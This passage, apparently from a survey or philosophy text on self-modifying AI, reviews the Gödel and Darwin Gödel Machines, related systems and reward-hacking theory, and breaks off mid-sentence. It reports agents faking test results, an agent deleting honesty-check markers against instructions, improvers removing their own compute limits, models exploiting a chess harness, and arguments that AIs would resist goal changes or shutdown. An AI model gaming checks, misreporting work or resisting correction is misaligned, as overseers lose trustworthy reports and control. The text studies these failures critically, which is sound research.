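The search routine generates candidate programs and tries to prove a theorem of this form about one of them:

u(switch to the candidate now) > u(keep running the present program)

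Once the machine has a proof, it hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the search routine. The proof compares switching to the candidate with keeping the present program, which would go on searching. The value of keeping the present program already includes every rewrite it could find later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent.

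Few designs, if any, favour the dependence claim more than this one. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), describes the goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function". A person writes the function, and every later change has to be an improvement by that standard. The machine may replace the function itself, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

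### Why such proofs are rarely available

Some proofs are easy. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine with an edit that takes negligible time, it can prove that the edit is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either option. For most useful changes, the proof is harder.

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time must ignore real improvements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because a programmer who cannot prove that a change will help can still try it and see.

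Proofs also take a long time to find. Schmidhuber's initial search routine tests small proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the running time. If the programming language has K instructions, a program l instructions long can get a share of K^−l. In a language with ten instructions, a program twenty instructions long would then get one part in 10^20. Even if that program needed only twenty steps to write the proof, the search could take around 60,000 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that his search is optimal in how its running time grows with the difficulty of the problem, but that result leaves out constant factors such as this 10^20. The machine could rewrite its search routine to reduce the factor, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite helps.

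For systems built on language models, the main obstacle to proving that a change will help is a lack of axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup, and its effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained. Nobody can derive from first principles how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new tool.

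The alternative is to make the change and measure the result. Schmidhuber's practical systems did this in the 1990s. They let a learning program modify itself, checked from time to time whether the program had received reward faster since each change, and undid the changes that had not helped.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code without requiring a proof. It starts with a single coding agent, a small Python program built around a language model. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that displays files or replaces their entire contents. The system then runs in cycles, each producing one new agent.

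It begins by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The choice is random but weighted:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half of its test tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05. The rule favours good agents that have been explored little, but weak agents always have some chance of being chosen.

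Next, a model reads the logs of the parent's failures. In the experiments this was a separate model, OpenAI's o1. It received the parent's code, the record of a failed task, and the official tests for that task with their results. It was told to propose one improvement that would help with any software project and to write it up as a feature request. Because o1 saw the official tests, it could in principle have passed on the answers, but the researchers inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of that.

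The parent then makes the requested change to its own code, and the edited copy is the offspring. The offspring first attempts ten tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts fifty more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents attempt 200 in total. The system archives every offspring that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent, and discards the rest. In the run on SWE-bench, only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code.

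### What it achieved

The researchers used two sets of test tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, though its tests have since turned out to have faults. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

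The edits behind these gains are ones a competent programmer might have made. The agents learned to display selected lines of a file instead of all of it, and to replace a passage without rewriting everything around it. One edit made the agent check its solution before submitting it. If the solution was empty or changed only test files, the agent started again, up to three attempts. Later agents produced several solutions and used a language model to pick the best.

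Two comparison runs show how much the design contributed. In one, the first agent made all the edits, so improved agents never modified others. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest working version. The figures below come from the subsets of tasks that the researchers used during the search, so the Polyglot scores differ from those on the full benchmark.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
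|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive of agents contributed more to the system's progress than self-reference did. When the editing agent never improved, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 points, a smaller effect than readers might expect from the phrase "AI that improves itself." Without the archive, a bad edit became the starting point for every later one, and progress almost stopped. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that did worse than their parents, and a system that kept only its top scorer would have discarded them.

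The improvements partly carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, against 19.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, the same model's score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the gains are general, but the second is weak evidence.

The system rewrote a lot of its own harness but nothing outside it. It could not change the language model's weights, the benchmark, the upkeep of the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It also had no access to the step in which o1 read the logs and proposed a change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might edit their own training scripts, which would let them change the weights too, but the researchers did not try this.

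### Other designs

An earlier system drew the boundary more tightly. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes any other program along with a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers could give it to itself. To score an improver I, they let it work on a set of tasks and averaged the results:

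score of I = average over the tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here, s is the starting solution to a task, u is the scoring function, and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver searched for a version of itself with a higher score.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabeled. The average score rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. These models are long out of date, but the contrast is still useful. The loop and the task were the same, so whether self-rewriting helped or hurt depended on the language model, which the system was not allowed to edit.

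Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computing time and model calls into the improver's own instructions, but later versions of the improver deleted these limits. The researchers then moved them into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but was not rewriting.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses which agents to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Suppose one agent scores 40 per cent and its offspring score 35, while another scores 30 and its offspring score 45. If both have the same number of offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives the first agent more weight. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second, because it estimates an agent's promise from its descendants' scores. Wang and colleagues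 report better results than earlier methods with less computing time. However, the researchers devised the better rule, not the agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine left the decision about what to change next to o1 and a fixed set of instructions. This design rested on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at improving itself. That is reasonable for coding, since editing an agent is a coding task, but getting better at writing poems does not make an agent better at editing Python. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the part that does the task and the part that decides what to change next into one editable program.

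One of the new tasks was to predict whether a scientific conference had accepted a paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0.0 on it. It reached 0.590 when the researchers rewrote its instructions by hand for this task, and the hyperagents reached 0.710 without such help. The difference between 0.590 and 0.710 was not statistically significant, and the first hyperagent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one. The more informative comparison is with a version in which the part that decides on changes could not itself change, and whose median score stayed at 0.0.

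Someone could object that this only moves the boundary, since a further level always decides how to change the level below. *Hyperagents* discusses this regress and tries to end it by letting the program that makes the changes also edit itself. But in the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the choice of parents all stayed fixed. In preliminary work, the researchers also tried letting the system edit the rule for choosing parents, and they say their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

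### Changing weights, notes and tools

All the systems described so far leave the language model's weights unchanged and rewrite the harness around it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by whether a system changes the weights or the harness. Ren and colleagues consider changes to the harness faster and easier to undo, but less lasting, than changes to the weights.

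A simple way for a model to train itself is to learn from its own successes. In STaR, a method that Zelikman and colleagues mention as a forerunner of their own work, a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the procedure trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Programs that mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves also produced their own training material. In both cases people wrote the learning algorithm, and something outside the model, either an answer key or the rules of the game, determined what counted as success. If a researcher starts the training, this does not count as self-modification, because the model has only supplied the examples.

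Other agents change only their instructions, notes or tools, and leave their weights and main code fixed. Voyager, an early example, explores the video game *Minecraft* and improves the programs it uses to do so. A note that an agent reads at the start of every job can alter its behaviour as much as an edit to its code.

### Who chose the fixed part?

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Who chose the fixed part |
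|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All its software, and its goal if the old goal provably approves | No software permanently; the starting goal and axioms judge the first change | The designer or user who writes the goal and axioms |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Language model, scoring, tasks | The researchers; the model's maker for the weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's Python code, including tools and workflow | Language model, log-reading step, benchmark, archive, choice of parents | The researchers; the model's maker for the weights |
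| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark, search by descendants' scores | The researchers |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for proposing changes | Language model, tasks, scoring; choice of parents in the main experiments | The researchers; the model's maker for the weights |
| Self-training of weights | The model's weights | Usually the learning algorithm and the source of feedback | The researchers or company running the training |
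| Agents that edit notes, instructions or tools | What the agent reads and calls on | Usually the weights and main code | The model's maker and the agent's developer |

The Gödel machine is the only system in this table that could rewrite everything, because every change would require a proof. The practical systems don't require proofs, and their designers instead prevent the program from changing the test and the search rule.

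These systems also rarely have a single designer. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an OpenAI model proposed changes to the code and an Anthropic model made them. The test tasks came from volunteers' bug reports, and the researchers wrote the loop that connected these parts. Anthropic and OpenAI had not designed their models for this experiment, but the new agents depended on what those models could do.

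### What the designers did not choose

People chose the fixed part of every system in the table, and no agent invented its own benchmark. An instrumentalist can reasonably count this in favour of the dependence claim. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced better coding agents because its designers wanted them and built a loop that selected for them.

The researchers did not choose the program that came out. For example, none of them asked for the rule that makes an agent start again after an empty solution, or decided that three attempts were better than five. They had asked for some general improvement, a model wrote this one, and it lasted because agents that contained it did well enough to have offspring. The researchers still controlled the system, because they could read the rule afterwards and could have removed it.

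An instrumentalist might compare this to commissioning a house, which serves the client's purpose even though the client does not choose every nail. The comparison holds only in part, because a builder usually understands what the client wants beyond the written order and can ask when the order is unclear, while a benchmark score provides neither that understanding nor a way to ask. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems, was closer to the builder's case because a person supplied some of the judgment. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave most of that work to an automatic test, which let it run for two weeks without anyone approving each edit. As a result, the designers' intentions affected the selection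 of new agents mainly through what the test measured.

The models that write the edits, along with chance, determine whatever the test does not measure. The better agents generally cost more to run than the first one because the score gave no credit for saving money. The score did not reward honesty either, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents faked the results of tests they had never run. The dependence claim is therefore true of the loop and the test, but it is true of the finished program only as far as the test measures what the designers wanted.

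## Why does optimising a written objective depart from what the designer meant?

Tests and targets that miss part of what people want caused problems long before programs could edit themselves. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem, now called Goodhart's law, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Zhang and colleagues quote the usual wording, which comes from Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

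A university ranking can reasonably count a low acceptance rate, which can be a sign that many good students want to attend. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a newspaper report about universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. An objective can also be met in an unintended way when nobody is trying to cheat. In another of the paper's examples, an automatic search for a circuit that would produce a regular signal arrived at one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

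### A worked example

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has ten hours of computing time a day. It spends *a* hours writing repairs and *b* hours checking them, and the firm cares about both. Checking is hard to measure, so the firm's specified objective counts only the time spent on repairs:

true value = ln a + ln b

specified objective = ln a

a + b ≤ 10

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra hour worth less than the one before. It also makes the true value fall without limit as either number approaches zero. The agent starts with one hour on each activity and leaves eight hours idle.

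| Hours on repairs and checking (a, b) | Specified objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first the agent spends its idle hours on repairs, and the objective and the firm's score both rise from 0 to 2.20, so the objective looks like a good one. After that, the agent can only spend more time on repairs by spending less on checking. Moving from 9 hours of repairs and 1 of checking to 9.9 and 0.1 adds only 0.10 to the objective but erases the firm's entire gain. The next step adds less than 0.01 and leaves the firm well below where it started.

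As the agent moves more time from checking to repairs, each minute moved does more harm relative to its benefit. At (9, 1), a minute moved loses about nine times as much value as it adds, and at (9.9, 0.1) the ratio is 99. Further search from (9, 1) can raise the objective by no more than ln 10 − ln 9, or about 0.105, while the loss in true value has no limit. The best division for the firm is five hours each, with a true value of 3.22. That division scores lower than (9, 1) on the specified objective, so an agent that started there would move away from it.

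The amount of harm depends on how bad it would be to neglect the omitted thing completely. If the true value were ln a + ln(b + 1), the firm could tolerate a day without any checking. The true value would start at 0.69, rise to 2.89 at (9, 1) and fall to 2.30 with no checking. The firm would lose something by letting the agent go too far, but would still be better off than at the start.

### Objectives that leave something out

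*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case. A person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot an objective that omits at least one attribute, and the robot maximises that objective.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not have settled. The minimum may still be tolerable, as in the version with ln(b + 1).

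Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. It concerns the set of states of the world that are both possible and worth at least some level of utility *u*. If this set is compact for every *u*, however low, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then fully optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below. Compactness here loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could fully optimise some incomplete objective while returning again and again to states worth at least *u*.

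Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they can put only two of the four into the objective. Whichever two they chose, optimising the objective left total value below its starting level.

The theorem applies to any robot that optimises fully, whatever method it uses, but it does not show when the decline begins. Real systems stop short of full optimisation, and many may stop while the objective is still doing more good than harm.

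The paper also describes two remedies. If the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, then a suitable objective rises only when the person is better off. This is hard to arrange, since the omitted attributes are often the ones nobody thought of. The other remedy is to change the objective as the robot works. At (9, 1), for instance, an extra hour is worth more in checking than in repairs, so the firm could switch the agent's objective to ln b and stop it when each task gets five hours.

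Changing the objective works only if the robot does not waste resources, moves slowly compared with the people supervising it, and does not prevent them from changing its objective. This last condition is the control claim, so changing the objective can remedy a failure of the dependence claim only while the control claim holds.

### When an objective cannot be hacked

A designer might look instead for a simplified objective that never ranks two outcomes the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such an objective exists. They use the word *policy* for a rule by which a system chooses its actions, and *proxy* for what this discussion has called the specified objective. If J is the average total reward that a policy earns, a proxy is *hackable* when there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

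J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Optimising a written objective can depart from what the designer meant when switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the score but lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, an optimiser can raise the score in any way without lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which she would prefer.

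Even the safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6. Because probabilities can differ by small amounts, a policy can give up a little of what the proxy counts in exchange for a lot of what it leaves out.

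Skalse and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions. They proved that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This remains true when only policies that already score well are considered, because their probabilities can still be changed slightly. If the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and does not score all policies equally. But the proof constructs this proxy by altering the true reward, and a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy.

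*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues largely agree. Their definition counts even pairs of policies that no optimiser would find. A dishwashing robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would have a low score and a high true reward, but nobody expects it to discover that policy. They say that being hackable is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite a study in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five out of nine settings.

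A weaker guarantee may be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired objective cannot be hacked relative to just two policies, the newly optimised one and a reference policy. There may still be a better policy that the objective does not favour. But the guarantee does address whether the new system is worse than the one it would replace, which is usually what an owner wants to know.

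### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, because of Goodhart's law, developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems.

They begin with the point that training never produces the model that satisfies the specified objective best. The shortfall has three parts:

excess error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

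The optimisation error arises because training does not reach the best available weights. The estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet. The approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent every possible solution. Maier and colleagues emphasise the estimation error because a limited sample changes what the system learns to do. A model trained mostly on photographs of insects on leaves may learn to detect the leaves rather than the insects.

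Next, they argue that even a perfectly satisfied objective would only stand in for what the developer wanted. They ask what happens to the developer's goal, G, as training selects models that score ever higher on the objective, M. In the mathematical results they rely on, the answer depends mainly on the *tails* of G and of the difference ξ = M − G, meaning how often each takes extreme values.

A hiring test shows why extreme values matter. An applicant's score is partly skill and partly luck. If skill varies enormously and luck only a little, the top scorers are very skilled, and raising the pass mark keeps improving the hires. If luck has the more extreme values, the top scores go increasingly to the lucky, and raising the pass mark eventually stops helping. Maier and colleagues call the first case benign and the second weak. In a third case, which they call strong, more selection makes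 the expected result worse. They consider the strong case a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, because such systems serve complicated human preferences, which the objective can fail to capture in many ways. Since nobody can tell in advance where more selection will start to make results worse, they propose that developers stop training early or restrict the model's capacity.

The first premise is true but proves little. A model that misclassifies one photograph in a million fails to satisfy its objective perfectly, but few of its users would care. Poor optimisation can even be useful. In the worked example, an agent that stopped at (9, 1) would optimise its objective poorly, and its firm would be better off as a result. Maier and colleagues recommend stopping training early, which means deliberately accepting a larger optimisation error.

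The argument about tails also needs an extra assumption to show that optimisation leads to disaster. If luck has nothing to do with skill, hiring the highest scorers can never give a firm worse people, on average, than hiring at random, however extreme the luck. The firm can do worse than random only if luckier candidates tend to be less skilled. The repairs in the worked example met the equivalent condition, because they took hours away from checking. Many real objectives probably meet it too, but this has to be shown case by case. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results they cite hold for specific families of distributions.

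If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit on optimisation comes before it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests a different policy, in which developers optimise in small steps and check what the objective omits.

Maier and colleagues could answer that such checks may come too late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Maier and colleagues also expect capable systems to resist correction, which would make a late discovery useless. But Goodhart's law does not show that such systems would resist correction, so that claim needs a separate argument. Without one, their paper gives good reason to distrust a rising score but only a weak case for a fixed ceiling.

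### The agent that removed the markers

An attempt to make the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents more honest produced a small, clear example of reward hacking, which Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking.

The agents' faked test results came from a fault in the language model behind them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it had to read a very long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one such log, it wrote that six tests had passed and described what each had checked. According to Sakana AI, such a log became part of the agent's record, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

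The researchers had the system try to fix this fault by rewriting its own code. They scored every agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented tool calls and, if the log was free of them, up to 1 more for using real tools every time it called the model. A perfect average was therefore 2.0. The program put special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

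In a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 without gaming the measure. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several fixes, such as deleting any claimed tool call that had not taken place. The model may still invent a tool's result after that fix, but deleting the false claim stops it from misleading anyone later.

Another agent removed the markers, against instructions, and scored a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of changes. The model then had no markers to imitate and the checking code had none to find, so the score would have been perfect whether or not the model had stopped inventing results.

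The edit looks innocent. Its comments describe a "structured format" for recording tool calls, and a programmer might have made the same change to tidy the code. We cannot tell from the code alone whether the model was trying to defeat the check. The agent would have ranked highest whatever the model intended, because the search favoured high scores and the score included no penalty for disobeying the instruction.

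This was one run on three tasks, so it shows that such a hack can happen but not how often. Zhang and colleagues report that agents hacked the score more often when they could see the checking code, so hiding the code helped but did not prevent hacking. The researchers discovered the trick because the archive recorded every change. They could then discard the agent, so the control claim still held even though the dependence claim had failed.

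### Faults in the benchmark itself

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because they understood all its tasks to be solvable. To create this version of the benchmark, OpenAI had hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of the benchmark's problems were close to impossible. The company had audited 138 problems (27.6 per cent of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. The tests or the description had serious faults in 82 of the audited problems (59.4 per cent).

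The most common fault, found in 49 problems, was a test that could be passed only by writing the solution in one particular way. One such test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. In one of these, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

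OpenAI picked these 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 per cent of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Faults of this kind can affect which agents a search keeps. Two agents may write equally good repairs, but the one that guesses the hidden name scores higher and is more likely to be used to produce new agents. How much this affected the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on how many faulty problems were among the tasks in its search. The effect probably does not explain most of the improvement, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used in that run, compared with 14.2 per cent for the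 first agent.

The audit also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or details of it, for certain tasks. This matters less for the Darwin Gödel Machine because its language model stayed fixed. The first and last agents therefore had access to the same memorised answers, although a better harness might have retrieved them more effectively.

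### When reward hacking spreads

The agent that removed the markers changed only its own harness, so the trick could not alter how the language model behaved elsewhere. Rewarding a hack during training, however, changes the model's weights, which also produce its behaviour in every other task.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) reported that learning to hack rewards in production training led to other kinds of misconduct. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and "emergent misalignment" is broad misconduct that results from training on something narrow. *School of Reward Hacks* found a similar spread of misconduct when models learned to hack harmless tasks.

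Researchers have tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they instruct the model to misbehave during training and then use it without that instruction. The idea is that a model that cheats on request is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. The researchers who proposed it reported better behaviour afterwards.

But the improvement may be partly an illusion. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may behave well in ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in its input triggers the old behaviour. In February 2026, two other researchers had raised a related doubt about inoculation prompting. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test for misconduct, the test becomes a target and is also subject to Goodhart's law.

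### Is it only bad specification?

An instrumentalist can accept all of this and blame the designer. The firm wrote ln a when it meant ln a + ln b, and the researchers forgot to penalise agents for removing the markers. On this view, the system pursued the objective its designers gave it, which was the wrong one. The dependence claim would then still hold, at least for designers who specify their objectives properly.

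Sometimes the designer simply chose the wrong objective. *Correlated Proxies* distinguishes reasonable proxies from objectives that never had anything to do with the goal, and choosing one of the latter is a mistake. The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is harder to explain this way, because its designers knew what they had left out and could not measure it.

Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares designing rewards to setting incentives for a worker when the employer can observe only part of the work. If the employer pays for what can be measured, the rest of the job tends to suffer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) grants that some failures are plain drafting errors, but argues that perfect specification of a reward is "routinely not possible". Contracts have gaps because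 complete ones would be impossible or too expensive to write. Similarly, some objectives would require a system to learn things that no known technique can teach it.

Human preferences are also hard to express as a written objective. Maier and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as fair or truthful, and that even one person's choices have been inconsistent in experiments. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no score a designer writes can represent that ranking.

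Complete specifications exist for some narrow tasks. A program can check a formal proof, and a proof that passes is usually all that the mathematician wanted. Three expert reviewers per problem did not produce a sound set of tests for software repair, which looks almost as well defined. An objective also has to cover the system that records success. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which the models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a strong chess engine. The rules of chess are complete, but the models often exploited flaws in the program that ran the game.

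Most of the work people want such systems to do therefore seems impossible to specify completely. The omissions matter more because a learning system tries different behaviours and may keep ones that score well only because of an omission. Ordinary tools don't search in this way, so the thermostat with its sensor above the radiator was wrong by the same amount every day.

The more programs a firm searches through, the more likely it is to choose one that exploits a flaw in the test. Suppose one possible program in a thousand exploits such a flaw and gets a perfect score, and no other program does. A firm that writes a single program has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending up with one that exploits the flaw. If it generates a thousand programs and keeps the top scorer, the chance is about 63 per cent. With five thousand, it is over 99 per cent, even though the test is equally faulty in all three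 cases.

If careful testing shows that an ordinary tool rarely has faults, its designer can reasonably conclude that harm will be rare too. The designer can't rely on that inference when a search selects for the test score, because rare faults can then decide the outcome. In one sense this is only a difference of degree, since the chance of this rises smoothly with the number of programs, and people also search for loopholes, as the universities did. For practical purposes, though, it seems enough to treat a system that searches for faults as a different kind of thing from a tool that merely has them.

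The instrumentalist can still reply that a person decided to run the search. Anyone who knows Goodhart's law can expect an intensive search to find gaps in the objective, and can choose a less intensive search or inspect the results. But the designer cannot predict which gap the search will find. Zhang and colleagues expected trouble with their markers, so they hid the checking code and told the agents to leave the markers alone, but the highest-scoring agent was still one they did not want.

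## Would a self-modifying system keep the objective it was given?

The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their tools and workflow, but not the benchmark used to evaluate them. A system that could also rewrite its own objective might replace a hard goal with an easy one. It might instead protect the goal it already had, which is called goal preservation. This would help a designer who gave the system the right goal, because the system would go on pursuing it, but it would be a problem if she gave it the wrong one.

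### The case for goal preservation

The classic argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) and concerns any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Changing its own software is unusually important for such a system because the change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it pursue its present goal from then on, but changing the goal would permanently hinder that pursuit.

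Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a chess-playing robot and a proposal to make it value checkers as well. The robot can only judge the proposal by its current goal, so it would rate the change as bad because it would play fewer games of chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) concludes that the robot would resist the change.

This argument does not require the robot to have feelings about chess. Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading. He points out that filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

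Omohundro allows a few exceptions, in which a system would change its own utility function. It might delete part of the function to save storage if it expects never to need that part. It might add a taste for revenge and show it to an opponent as a deterrent. He also warns about badly written functions. If a game-playing robot's function refers to an internal counter of games won, the robot can raise the counter without playing. He thinks the problem disappears if the function refers to what people actually want to happen, but Goodhart's law makes such a function hard to write.

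The argument is weaker on why a system would have a utility function at all. Omohundro appeals to a theorem of economics about agents with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep driving from city to city until the petrol runs out. He argues that a self-improving system would notice such weaknesses and remove them unless the drawbacks were too great. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem shows only that such an agent will lose resources in certain circumstances, not that an AI will be driven to become consistent. Many people have circular preferences but never meet anyone who exploits them.

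### Any goal, but similar means

Bostrom generalised the argument in two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A very intelligent system could aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and he adds that it does not imply that giving a system a goal that respects human beings would be easy.

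Orthogonality treats intelligence much as the instrumental view treats a knife.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include survival and keeping one's final goals unchanged. A sensible agent would still revise its subgoals as it learns. For software, Bostrom considers keeping final goals more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, provided the other copies have the same goal.

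If both theses are true, a designer can freely choose a system's final goal but will also get some behaviour they didn't ask for. For example, the chess robot was built to play chess, but it also has a reason to stay switched on.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Whether an agent would keep its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model to show this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Each step has a value between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less, so the total value is at most 1/(1 − γ).

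Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating Q, the value of an action:

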